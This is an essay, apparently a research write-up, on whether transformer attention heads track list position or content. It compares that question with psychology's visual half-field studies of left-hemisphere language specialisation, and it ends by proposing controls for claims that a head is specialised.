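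Repetition also affects the model's choice more than grammar does. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. John gives the drink in both versions, so a model that identified grammatical roles should have done equally well on both.

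### The letter B or the second option

Multiple-choice questions confound letter with position, because B is always the second option. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picks a letter on MMLU. They found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right option's letter and copy it.

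Each letter comes before its option, so the causal mask keeps the option's text out of the letter's vector. Other heads first move information about the correct option to the end of the prompt, and the correct letter heads use it to select a letter. That information could identify the option by its letter ("B") or by its position ("second").

Lieberum and colleagues first showed that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to preserve its performance on ordinary questions. They then changed the labels and patched in this reduced attention:

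- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, it recovered one third to half of the loss. Part of what the heads match therefore carries over to new letters, and part is specific to A, B, C and D.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute. But Chinchilla did badly on these questions anyway, so the result says little about what the heads do when the model succeeds.
- Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introduction made no significant difference.

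In one of the main heads, the key for the second option pointed in much the same direction whatever its label. But the part of the key that distinguished the options was smaller for random letters, and smaller still for numbers. The head seems to use a general feature for position in a list, which works best with the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that Chinchilla may have seen many more lists labelled A to D than lists labelled with random letters.

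They also considered whether the heads match token positions, such as "attend to token 110", but argued against this partly because patching worked between prompts of different lengths. That argument is weak because the patch took the keys and the query from the same prompt, so a match on token position would have survived. Better evidence comes from the keys for each letter, which formed tight clusters across many prompts even though the letters were at different token positions.

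"Correct letter" thus accurately describes what the heads copy, but they select it partly by its place in the list and partly by the letter itself. A more direct test would keep the four familiar letters and shuffle them into the order D, B, A, C. A head that does not distinguish "first" from "A" would then divide its attention between the first option and the third.

Some of Chinchilla's other heads mostly attend to a single letter regardless of which answer is correct. On a test set where the answer was always B, a head that always attended to B would be indistinguishable from a correct letter head.

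Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, separated position from label more carefully. They analysed three open models, asking each question with the right answer in each of the four positions and with three sets of labels. When the labels were unusual, such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models (Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B) sometimes scored A, B, C and D highly at first and switched to the actual labels only in late layers.

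That would make sense if the middle layers selected a position and later layers converted it into a label. It would be strong evidence for this only if the letter favoured early on matched the correct option's position, for example B when the correct option was second. Otherwise, the models may just expect one of the usual letters after a multiple-choice question.

Labels also affect how strongly such heads respond in Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent model for images and text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads that ranked among the top ten for copying the option label under every set of labels tested, but how sharply they singled out one label varied between sets.

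### Three ways to find what Tim loves

Multiple choice and name copying involve only a few candidates. With a longer list, a model has more positions to distinguish. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models retrieve one member of a pair given the other in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Earlier work on lists of two or three pairs had found that models do this by position.

They designed pairs of prompts for which different methods give different answers:

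| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They saved the residual stream at the end of the second prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the original prompt. The new answer shows what the patched vector carried:

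- "Jam" means it carried a place. Ann was second in the second prompt, and jam is second in the original.
- "Ale" means it carried the name "Ann", because Ann loves ale in the original. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means it carried a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means the patch had no effect.

A model needs the reflexive mechanism for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't find Tim by looking for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the vector at "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question.

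The answer "pie" might also mean that the model had already retrieved the word before the patch. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer was "cod", which did not occur in the original prompt. Patching did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. At the earlier layer, then, the vector carried a pointer rather than the word itself, and the original prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

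In lists of 20 groups, the use of each method varied with the group's place in the list. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, position determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Lexical or reflexive retrieval accounted for much of the rest. Many other answers matched none of the three methods but fell close to the place that the patch pointed to, which suggests that the model's positional information was imprecise. The broad pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

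As the number of groups grew from 3 to 20, position became a less reliable cue in the middle of the list but stayed strong at the ends, a pattern that a study of short lists would have missed. Urrutia and colleagues likewise saw Gemma's heads behave differently on name-colour pairs depending on the position of the pair being asked about.

Here too, "position" means place in the list rather than the token's number in the input. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the results changed little at first, even with ten times as many tokens. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened.

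They then fitted a formula that predicts how a patched model spreads its probability over the 20 candidates. The similarity score in the table is 1 for a perfect match, and I average it here over three kinds of question:

| What the formula includes | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| One exact place only | 0.44 |
| A blurred place only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
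| Equal probability for every candidate | 0.50 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 0.95 and 0.44, but much of it comes from requiring position to pick out exactly one place. When the formula instead lets position indicate a range of nearby places, with a wider range in the middle of the list, position alone does better than the other two mechanisms together. The evidence therefore suggests that models don't use a purely positional method, but still rely heavily on position.

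These shares describe what happens when the patch makes the methods conflict. In an ordinary prompt, all the methods lead to the same answer. The patch also replaces the whole vector at the end of the prompt, so it shows what information is present at that layer but not which heads put it there. The results therefore support a label for the model's method, but not whether that label applies to any single head.

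### How position encoding changes the mix

If a model relies partly on an item's place in a list, the way it encodes position should affect how much it does so. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, September 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, using lists of 20 items and 29 kinds of question. Thirteen of the models use rotary encoding in the same way in every layer. The other nine are hybrids that vary it between layers, and some of these leave it out of the layers that can attend to the whole text.

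The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined ranged from 0.59 to 1.85 across the rotary models and from 0.28 to 0.53 across the hybrids, so the two ranges did not overlap.

Enouen and Galhotra conclude that rotary models rely primarily on position. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every rotary model, but lexical and reflexive answers together outnumbered positional ones in nine of the thirteen. The clear separation between the groups also depends on how one counts the answers that matched no mechanism, which made up as much as 43% of a model's total. Some may be near misses by position. Under the extreme assumption that all of them are positional, the hybrid SmolLM3 would have a higher positional share than three of the rotary models.

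The 22 models also differ in training data and much else. Enouen and Galhotra therefore compared three models with 665 million parameters each, which another team had trained with the same settings. In two of them, half the layers could attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The task was to say which box an object was in, and they also trained linear probes on the vector at each box's letter. One probe predicted the box's place in the list, and the other predicted the object in it:

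| Model | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Probe for place | Probe for object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding and full attention in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Half the layers local, rotary encoding in all | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Half the layers local, rotary encoding only in those | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Local attention alone did not make the model less positional, but combining it with the removal of rotary encoding from the other layers did. The model with both changes also had the least readable information about position. After further training on longer texts, the third model was clearly the least positional. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the layers that can attend to the whole list have no direct information about position, which makes it harder to number the items consistently. Each design was trained only once, so the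 study can't show how much the results would vary by chance.

The object probe controls for position, which the "The dog barked" example did not. Enouen and Galhotra placed the objects at random in each prompt, so position could not help the probe, and its 99% accuracy must come from information about the object. The probe for an item's place in the list has no such control. The items had nearly the same wording, so place was closely tied to token position, and the probe could have used either. Adding filler of varying length between the items would separate the two.

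The information a probe could read was again a poor guide to what the model used. In the fully rotary model, the probe identified the place in the list almost 95% of the time, but only 17.6% of the answers after patching followed it. From the probe alone, a researcher might have concluded that layer 15 was specialised for list order.

The designs also had different strengths. Enouen and Galhotra hid numbers in long texts, labelled each with a key, and asked the models to find numbers by their keys. When a question called for several numbers that shared a key, the least positional model scored 80.8% and the fully rotary one 35.0%. When the models had to choose one of four keys that shared two of their four words, the least positional model scored 57.4% and the fully rotary one 84.6%. A model that matches content should have trouble with similar keys. But the other model with local layers also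 dropped to 75.4%, although patching had shown it to be at least as positional as the fully rotary one, so the retrieval method can't explain the whole difference.

### What a positional method predicts on reordered inputs

A component that carries information about position can be specialised in the strict sense even if its semantic label is wrong. The evidence from this task supports a label such as "position of the repeated name" for the S-inhibition heads. Showing that they are specialised for that role would also require comparing their effect on other tasks, and the six patching results don't include that comparison.

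Such a component differs from the head that always attends to token 2. The place it carries is worked out afresh for each input, so reordering the input need not cause errors. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences that Wang and colleagues tested, which included both orders of the names. A reordered test set would expose a head tied to token 2 but could easily miss this kind of positional method. Combining reordering with patching would reveal it:

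| Test | Always fetches one fixed place | Works out a place, then fetches it | Matches the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the list and rerun the model | Wrong for most orders | Right | Right |
| Reorder the list and patch in the place or name carried in the old order | Wrong for most orders | Fetches whatever now stands in the old place | Right |

The effect of an ablation should also depend on where the queried item is in the list. If Gemma relies on position mainly at the ends, removing the components that encode position should reduce accuracy most on questions about the first and last items. A researcher might therefore judge those components essential for retrieval after asking only about the last item, but nearly irrelevant after asking only about the middle.

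Another test uses the model's mistakes and needs no access to its activations. Suppose a list of 20 people and their foods has Joanna in tenth position, Peter in eleventh and Joanne in eighteenth, and the question asks for Joanna's food. A model that relies on position should sometimes answer with Peter's food, while a model that matches names should sometimes answer with Joanne's. If Peter and Joanne swap positions, the positional model's mistakes should change to Joanne's food, because she is now next to Joanna, and the name-matching model's mistakes should stay the same.

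## What did psychology learn from the same problem with the two halves of the visual field?

From the 1950s onwards, psychologists flashed words to the left or right of the point where a person was looking, and people usually recognised more of the words on the right. Many researchers took this as evidence that the left half of the brain specialises in language. Others argued that it came from reading habits or from the way the words were displayed, which would mean that researchers had mistaken an effect of the words' position for a difference between the two halves of the brain.

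### How the half-field method works

The fixation point, where a person is looking, divides the visual field into left and right halves. Information from each half first reaches the opposite hemisphere of the brain, whichever eye receives it, so a word to the right of fixation reaches the left hemisphere first. The two hemispheres then exchange information through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres.

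In a typical experiment, the participant looks at a central point while a word appears to one side, usually for less than a fifth of a second, which is too brief for the eyes to move to it. The participant then names the word or decides whether it is a real word. If the left hemisphere is better at words, participants should do better with words on the right, because information about them reaches that hemisphere directly. Information about words on the left must either be processed by the right hemisphere or cross the corpus callosum first.

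Inferring a specialised left hemisphere from an advantage for words shown on the right requires assuming that the side of the display matters only because it determines which hemisphere gets the word first. A similar assumption led the researcher with 100 sentences like "The dog barked" to apply the label "subject head" to a head that always attends to token 2.

### Rival explanations

Mishkin and Forgays (1952), in *Word recognition as a function of retinal locus*, attributed the right-field advantage to practice. In English, the next words always lie to the right of fixation, so the parts of the retina that receive the right field get more training in recognising words. Yiddish is read from right to left, so it should train the parts that receive the left field. People who read both languages recognised English words better on the right and Yiddish words better on the left, but the Yiddish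 difference was small. Orbach pointed out in *A further study of retinal locus* that one could therefore argue that recognising Yiddish words differed in kind from recognising English ones. He later found that people who had learned English first recognised even Yiddish words better on the right, while those who had learned Yiddish first recognised them better on the left.

Heron proposed in 1957 that the cause is what people do after the word disappears. On his theory, which *Critique of Heron's Directional-Reading Conflict Theory of Scanning* (1969) partly accepts, people scan the fading impression of a display much as they would read it, going to the beginning and then working rightwards. Both movements go right when an English word is to the right of fixation, but when the word is to the left, people have to move left to its beginning and then come back. The theory also explains why people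 often identify letters better on the *left* when letters appear on both sides at once, which is hard to explain on the hemispheric account. A scan that starts at the far left would reach the letters on the right last, when the impression of them has faded most.

Kinsbourne explained the advantage by attention. As Karim and Kojima (2010) explain in *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, he proposed that verbal material activates the left hemisphere, which draws attention to the right. People then recognise words on that side better because they are already attending to it. Kinsbourne accepted that the left hemisphere handles language, but he did not need the direct route to explain the advantage.

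Kirsner and Schwartz (1986), in *Words and hemifields*, argued that ordinary facts about vision were enough. Readers rely heavily on a word's first letters, and people see less sharply further from fixation. Suppose that a five-letter English word is 2 degrees wide and its nearer edge is 2 degrees from fixation. Each letter then takes up 0.4 degrees, and the distances from fixation to the centres of the first and last letters are:

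| Side of the word | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.2° | 3.8° |
| Left | 3.8° | 2.2° |

A word's most useful letter is easier to see when the word is in the right visual field, so people would read words better there even if both hemispheres were equally good at reading.

Sergent drew attention to how images are displayed. Fendrich and Gazzaniga (1990), in *Hemispheric Processing of Spatial Frequencies in Two Commissurotomy Patients*, summarise her findings and related ones. Blurring or dimming an image, showing it more briefly or moving it further from fixation harmed performance more in the right visual field than in the left. Making it smaller sometimes harmed performance more in the left. Sergent inferred that the left hemisphere is better at fine detail and the right at coarse patterns. If so, changing an image's size or exposure time could shift the advantage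 from one side to the other while the task stayed the same.

Sergent's explanation depends on the particular display, but the others predict which side should do better when the script or layout changes:

| Explanation | English word | Hebrew word | Hebrew word with its letters stacked vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a specialised left hemisphere | Right | Right | Right |
| Attention drawn to the right by verbal material | Right | Right | Right |
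| Reading practice | Right | Left | Left |
| Scanning after exposure | Right | Left | Neither |
| Distance of the first letter | Right | Left | Neither |

### Scripts that run the other way

Early results from Hebrew were inconclusive. When Orbach tested native Hebrew readers in the 1960s, they recognised English words better on the right but showed no reliable difference for Hebrew words. However, right-handers recognised more Hebrew words on the right and left-handers more on the left, which reading practice alone would not predict. Orbach also noted that Hebrew readers get some left-to-right practice from reading long numbers and music.

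A later comparison supports the hemispheric account more clearly. *The contribution of the two hemispheres to lexical decision in different languages* reports a large right-field advantage in both Hebrew and English when participants decided whether a string of letters was a word. If practice, scanning or the first letter were the main cause, the advantage should have moved to the left field in Hebrew.

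Reading direction affects how people take in ordinary text. *Reading Direction and the Central Perceptual Span in Urdu and English* reports that Urdu readers, who read from right to left, take in more useful information from the left of fixation, where the next words are. Yet the right hemisphere, which receives that side first, is remarkably poor at recognising single flashed words. Years of practice at using text on one side evidently need not improve recognition of isolated words there.

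Evidence from children also counts against practice as the main cause. In 1953, Forgays tested pupils from second grade to college and found essentially no difference between the two visual fields until about eighth grade, after which the right-field advantage stayed roughly constant. Practice should have produced a gradual increase. In another study, seventh-graders who read at a third-grade level had as large an advantage as normal readers. But the late start is also hard to explain by hemispheric differences, because Kimura found a right-ear advantage for spoken digits in children as young as four, and researchers often attribute that advantage to the left hemisphere too.

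### Controlling the letters

Stacking a word's letters vertically puts them all at the same horizontal distance from fixation and removes the conflict between leftward and rightward scanning. In 1965, Barton, Goodglass and Shai showed vertical words to bilinguals whose first language was Hebrew. The right-field advantage remained for English words and for words in Hebrew letters. Only the direct-route and attention explanations in the table predict this for both scripts. But people rarely read vertical words, so they may not recognise them in the usual way.

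Another control keeps the word horizontal but changes the task. In the Reicher–Wheeler task, participants see a word briefly and then choose between two words that differ by one letter, such as "word" and "work". Someone who saw only "wor" cannot tell which is right, because those letters fit both choices. Across the experiment, the letter that differs occurs at every position in the word.

*Lateralized Word Recognition* combined this task with an eye-tracker and found that words on the right had an advantage at every letter position. Accuracy followed the same U-shaped curve from the first letter to the last on both sides. If the first letter's distance from fixation fully explained the advantage, it should have been greatest for first letters and reversed for last letters, which are closer to fixation when the word is on the left. The results are good evidence against Kirsner and Schwartz's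 claim that a hemispheric account is unnecessary. Their criticism still applies to experiments without such a control, where letter distance could have produced some or all of the advantage.

### Checking where people look

The half-field method also depends on people looking where the researcher asks. A participant who expects a word on the right and looks slightly towards it will see it better and may bring part of it into the left half of the field.

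Almabruk, Paterson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Effects of Divided Hemispheric Processing on Word Recognition*, tested Arabic, which is read from right to left, under strict control of fixation. Using an eye-tracker, they showed a word only after the participant had looked at the fixation point continuously for 0.3 seconds. Each of their two experiments had 12 native Arabic speakers. In one, participants did the Reicher–Wheeler task with words shown for 33 milliseconds. In the other, they judged whether strings shown for 150 milliseconds were real words. In both experiments, words starting 2 degrees from fixation were recognised better on the right than on the left.

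Arabic was a useful choice because its informative letters are spread through the word rather than concentrated at the beginning. The distance of the first letter should therefore matter less than in English, while practice and scanning should favour the left. But the participants were in Britain and presumably also read English, which could have given them some practice in the other direction.

They also used only their dominant eye, which is another possible confound. Each eye usually does better with the half of the visual field on its own side. Lavidor, Alexander and McGraw (2009), in *Word recognition processes modulate the naso-temporal asymmetry of the human visual field*, found that this anatomical advantage affected Hebrew readers' judgements about words but not English readers'. If most of the Arabic readers used their right eye, this effect could have contributed to their advantage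 on the right.

The right-side advantage disappeared for words starting 0.15 degrees from fixation, which fell entirely within the fovea (the small central area of sharpest vision). Almabruk and colleagues take this as evidence against a functional division between the hemispheres in the fovea. On the traditional view, both hemispheres receive everything in it.

Ellis and Brysbaert, in *Split fovea theory and the role of the two cerebral hemispheres*, defend the opposite view, that the fovea is split between the hemispheres. They cite careful tests showing that people blind in one half of the visual field could see no more than half a degree past the midline. They also describe a patient after surgeons had cut the connections between her hemispheres. She could compare two shapes about 90% of the time when both were on the same side of fixation, but only 55% to 60% of the time when they were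 on opposite sides, even if one was just a quarter of a degree from fixation. Guessing would give 50%. If the fovea is split, then the words near fixation did go mostly to one hemisphere first, and the half-field comparison failed to show it. Either way, equal scores on the two sides would not show that the hemispheres are equally good at language.

Eye-tracking does not rule out Kinsbourne's explanation that verbal material draws attention to the right, because people can attend to one side without moving their eyes. The Reicher–Wheeler task does not rule it out either, because it prevents guessing from part of a word but not shifts of attention.

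### Patients with separated hemispheres

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. In these "split-brain" patients, researchers can test each hemisphere with much less help from the other. Ellis and Brysbaert describe a 1993 study in which Corballis and Trudel asked one such patient, L.B., to read aloud short strings of letters:

| | Right of fixation | Left of fixation | Across fixation |
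|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Nonwords | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The right hemisphere could apparently recognise familiar words, so reading is not exclusive to the left hemisphere. The large difference was in nonwords, and the distance of the first letter from fixation does not easily explain it, because reading a nonword requires every letter, and the letters as a group are equally far from fixation on both sides. However, the result comes from one patient and ten items per condition. Reading aloud also favours the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, but L.B. read nine words correctly in the left visual field, which suggests that speaking was not the main obstacle.

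Fendrich and Gazzaniga tested Sergent's theory of fine and coarse detail in two split-brain patients, J.W. and V.P., and in 12 people with intact brains. Participants saw two patches of stripes on one side of fixation and judged whether the stripes ran in the same direction. If the left hemisphere specialises in fine detail, the right field should do relatively better as the stripes get finer:

| Participant | Side | 1 stripe cycle per degree | 2 | 4 | 8 |
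|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.W. | Right | 81% | 83% | 77% | 63% |
| J.W. | Left | 67% | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| V.P. | Right | 72% | 63% | 58% | 50% |
| V.P. | Left | 84% | 84% | 77% | 59% |
| Intact brains | Right | 82% | 85% | 82% | 73% |
| Intact brains | Left | 86% | 83% | 83% | 79% |

J.W. showed the opposite pattern, V.P. did better on the left throughout, and the people with intact brains showed no reliable change between the sides. Two patients can't refute a general theory, especially since epilepsy and surgery may have changed how their brains divide the work. Karim and Kojima also cite other behavioural and imaging studies that support the theory. Even if Sergent's theory is wrong, the effects of blur and exposure could still be real. Fendrich and Gazzaniga mention the possibility that any increase in visual difficulty favours the right hemisphere. Experimenters would still have to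 keep the display constant before attributing a change in which side does better to language.

### Words on the right, syllables on the left

In 2003, Voyer and Boudreau tested people on the same syllables, such as "ba" and "ga", in spoken and written form. Participants did better with their right ear, as people usually do with speech, but better with the left visual field. They may have seen the few syllables so often that they stopped reading them and started recognising them as shapes.

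An online experiment from 2024 tested this explanation with 52 adults, half of them left-handed. It used six syllables and four words ("bower", "dower", "power" and "tower"), all repeated many times. One item appeared on each side, and an arrow showed which to report. The fitted results imply that people correctly reported about 34% more syllables on the left than on the right, but about 57% more words on the right than on the left. Neither advantage changed reliably over the three blocks of trials, so repetition does not seem to be the cause. The researchers suggest that people process written syllables as spatial patterns and words as language.

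Two features of the display could also explain part of this result. The syllables appeared for 80 milliseconds and the words for 150, and short exposure tends to favour the left field. The four words also differed only in their first letter, which was closer to fixation when the word was on the right. Either left-hemisphere specialisation or letter distance could therefore produce the right-field advantage for words. Letter distance can't explain the left-field advantage for syllables, because they also differed only in their first letter.

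The same participants also heard the syllables and words, with a different item in each ear. On average, they did better with the right ear for both. But a person with a large right-ear advantage did not tend to have a large right-field advantage. Scores agreed within hearing and within vision, but only weakly between the two. If both methods measured a single degree of left-hemisphere dominance for language, their scores should have agreed better.

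### Reading habits and the pull to the left

People often favour the left side of pictures. Many researchers attribute this to the right hemisphere's role in spatial attention, and others to the habit of starting at the left of a page. Experiments on this preference test whether reading habits can produce a difference between the sides, but they do not explain the right-field advantage for words.

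Friedrich and Elias (2014), in *Behavioural asymmetries on the greyscales task*, showed people two bars and asked which looked darker. Each bar shaded from black at one end to white at the other, and the two were mirror images, equally dark overall. Scores ranged from −96, for always choosing the bar with its dark end on the left, to +96, for always choosing the other. The average was −34.6 for 54 native readers of left-to-right languages and −0.99 for 43 native readers of right-to-left languages. An earlier study had found a leftward bias in readers of both kinds of language, but it included only 20 Hebrew readers.

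If each group's score is the sum of a shared part and a part that changes sign with reading direction, the shared part is the average of the two scores, −17.8, and the reading part is half their difference, 16.8. Wang and colleagues could similarly separate the effects of position and name in GPT-2 Small because they had cases where the two conflicted.

The calculation assumes that the habit is equally strong in both groups, which is unlikely because all the right-to-left readers were also fluent in English and lived in Canada. If their two habits cancelled out, their score of −0.99 would be the shared part, and almost all of the other group's leftward bias would come from reading. The result is good evidence that reading direction matters, but not a reliable estimate of how much. Evidence from Japanese, which people read in more than one direction, also points to habit, as its readers have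 a less pronounced bias when they explore images, according to *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*.

The evidence against habit comes mainly from Spotorno and Tatler's *What's left of the leftward bias in scene viewing?* They asked people to search for an object in a picture of a real scene and recorded the first eye movement. If reading habits trigger a default movement to the left before people have processed the picture, first movements to the left should be fast and inaccurate, while those to the right should be slower and more accurate because people have to suppress the default. People tended to look left first, but Spotorno and Tatler found no evidence for a significant effect of reading habits.

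General right-hemisphere dominance did not explain the results either, since it should have helped people find objects on the left whatever the cue. Their first eye movements went towards objects on the left more often when the cue was a word, but not when it was a picture of the object. The simplest version of Kinsbourne's explanation would predict the reverse, because words should activate the left hemisphere and direct the eyes to the right.

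Spotorno and Tatler suggest that the right hemisphere specialises in forming a mental image of the object that a word names. They had considered this possibility in advance, but had also derived the opposite prediction from the left hemisphere's role in language. Their result supports this account less strongly because they could have explained a result favouring either side. The result is evidence against a fast, automatic movement to the left during search, but it does not disprove the differences between people who read in different directions.

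### A flawed measure of a real specialisation

Evidence that the left hemisphere specialises in language has always come from other sources besides flashed words. In 1861, Broca connected loss of speech with damage to the left side of the brain, and many studies of patients later supported him. Another test temporarily disables one hemisphere by injecting a sedative into the artery that supplies it. When Milner and colleagues tested patients this way in the 1960s, they found that the left hemisphere controlled speech in 93% of right-handers and 65% of left-handers. Using brain imaging, Cohen and colleagues found a region in the left hemisphere that responded to written words on either side of fixation, which helps separate the effect of content from that of position.

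Even if the distance of the first letter had explained the entire right-field advantage for English words, this flaw in the half-field method would not have refuted the left hemisphere's specialisation, because people with damage to that hemisphere would still have lost their speech.

The left hemisphere's specialisation for speech does not validate the method either. Agreement with an established fact is weak support for a measure when a confound predicts the same result. If the position of the first letter makes English words on the right easier to recognise, a person whose right hemisphere controls speech could still recognise words better on that side. The test would misclassify the people it was supposed to identify, but its average result would look correct because the left hemisphere controls speech in most people.

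Even with good controls, a score for one side of the visual field does not measure one hemisphere alone. In *The contribution of the two hemispheres to lexical decision in different languages*, performance on the left in Hebrew and English was much worse when a distracting item appeared on the right at the same time. The study suggests that either the right hemisphere normally gets help from the left, or the left hemisphere handles both sides. A good score for words on the left could therefore depend on the left hemisphere.

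The labels also became narrower as the tests improved. For instance, "visuospatial" may be too broad a description of the right hemisphere's advantage. Corballis, Funnell and Gazzaniga (2002), in *Hemispheric asymmetries for simple visual judgments in the split brain*, noted that their earlier work with split-brain patients suggested this advantage might be limited to tasks with an explicit spatial component.

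### How far the comparison with transformers goes

The comparison with transformers is an analogy, since findings about the visual field are not direct evidence about attention heads. But both kinds of experiment can confound content with location. An English word's first letter is closer to fixation when the word appears on the right than on the left, and in sentences of the form "The dog barked", the subject is always token 2. In both cases, repeating the experiment with more examples of the same form makes the result more precise but doesn't show what caused it.

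Reversing the order helps in both cases too, because the explanations then predict different results. But it can change more than the order. Hebrew and English readers differ in their languages and schooling as well as their reading direction, just as moving an English word can change its grammatical role. A result that only partly reverses may reflect two causes acting together, as in the greyscales task.

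The half-field method works because each hemisphere receives one half of the visual field first, so researchers can choose which hemisphere gets a word first by choosing where to show it. The analogy with transformers fails here because a word's position does not select a head. All the heads in an ordinary attention layer can read the same earlier tokens. Better performance when the subject is at token 2 would therefore not be enough to identify the head responsible.

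The two fields also differ in what researchers can control. Psychologists usually compare two hemispheres that they can't switch off in a healthy person, so they infer each hemisphere's role from behaviour. Interpretability researchers can remove any of hundreds of heads and measure the effect, but choosing the best head from so many risks chance findings, which a comparison between two hemispheres largely avoids. Interpretability researchers can also run the same model on the same content in new positions, whereas psychologists can't give one person two different histories of learning to read.

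## Which controls would a claim of specialisation have to pass?

A claim such as "this head finds subjects" has other rivals besides position, and no single test removes them all. A sensible order starts with tests that need only new inputs and leaves the more elaborate interventions for later:

| Test | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Put each type of content at each position | The head follows position |
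| Choose heads on some examples, measure them on others, and compare them with random heads from the same layers | The effect is luck, or any head in those layers would have it |
| Measure the damage on closely matched tasks | The head supports the model in general |
| After ablation, restore the head's output at selected tokens | The head matters at other tokens than the claim assumes |
| Copy the head's output into a different prompt, with controls | The head carries general context or a particular answer |

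All of this assumes that the ablation removes the right numbers and that the score has room to fall.

### Crossing content with position

Suppose the researcher with the "The dog barked" sentences moves on to sentences with two animals. After each one she asks either "Who did it?" or "Who did it happen to?", and she ablates the head she suspects of finding subjects. She measures damage as the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. Counting the comma as a token, her invented results are:

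| Right answer | Example | Question | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject at token 2 | "The **dog** chased the cat" | Who did it? | 1.0 |
| Non-subject at token 2 | "The **cat**, the dog chased" | Who did it happen to? | 0.9 |
| Subject at token 5 | "The cat, the **dog** chased" | Who did it? | 0.1 |
| Non-subject at token 5 | "The dog chased the **cat**" | Who did it happen to? | 0.0 |

Position affects the damage more than content does. For either type of word, the damage is 0.9 greater at token 2 than at token 5, whereas at either position it is only 0.1 greater when the answer is a subject.

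If she had used only ordinary sentences such as "The dog chased the cat", she would have compared 1.0 with 0.0 and attributed the whole difference to content. But that comparison changes content and position together, which would have been easy to miss because both questions are about the same words in the same order.

She should report all four numbers, because averages can mislead. If the damage were 1.0 for subjects at token 2 and zero in the other three cases, position and content would each have an average effect of 0.5, even though the head would matter only for subjects at token 2.

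In both kinds of sentence, token 2 is the first noun, so the 0.9 could come from its position or from its being the first noun. Openings of different lengths, such as "Yesterday" or "Late last night", would separate the two by moving the first noun to different positions.

Rivière and Trott used their filler phrases to move content in this way. The smallest Pythia model had two leading candidate heads, both in layer 3. When they inserted "kind of" before the ambiguous word, head 1 still attended to the clarifying word, but head 2 attended mainly to "of".

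A simpler check had missed this. It subtracted each head's usual attention to the previous token from its attention to the clarifying word. By this measure, head 2 was the only one in its layer that still showed a significant preference for the clarifying word at the end of training. But a head could pass this check just by attending to the previous token more strongly from nouns than from other words, whether or not that token is a clarifying word.

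The ablation results agreed with those of the subtraction. Removing head 1 did harm earlier in training and removing head 2 did more later, so in the finished model ablation gave more evidence for head 2, the head that follows position. Rivière and Trott could not repeat the ablation on the altered sentences, because the human ratings they scored the models against covered only the original sentences. In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating the leading heads had only about a thirtieth of the effect, and none in the layer where that model did best.

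### Random heads and matched tasks

Huang excluded the five copying heads when drawing random heads from the same layers for comparison. Four of the five came from the first two layers, so some could otherwise have ended up in their own comparison group.

Components that matter more than random heads may still support many tasks rather than one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), ablating a set of shared circuit components reduced accuracy much more than ablating a random set of equal capacity. But ablating one task's circuit harmed a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. The circuits overlapped because they consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers.

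The choice of matched tasks determines how much such a comparison can exclude. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a short record with a website's name and its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet, and asked for one of the two. They then measured the same heads on three other tasks:

- naming the record's category
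- saying what "IP" stands for, with the record still in the prompt
- answering an arithmetic question, with no record

The two tasks that keep the record are the most useful, because a head that helps the model read such records, whatever the question, should matter in those tasks too.

Kadir and colleagues scored each head by how much ablating it damaged retrieval, minus the *average* damage to the other three tasks. This rule is lenient because a head can pass even if it matters more for a different task. Suppose ablating a head does 0.5 nats of damage to retrieval, 0.9 to the meaning of "IP" and none to the other two tasks. The average is 0.3, so the head passes with a score of 0.2. Subtracting the largest damage instead would give −0.4, and the head would fail. They did also filter out heads whose activity did not distinguish real retrieval from questions that merely used network vocabulary.

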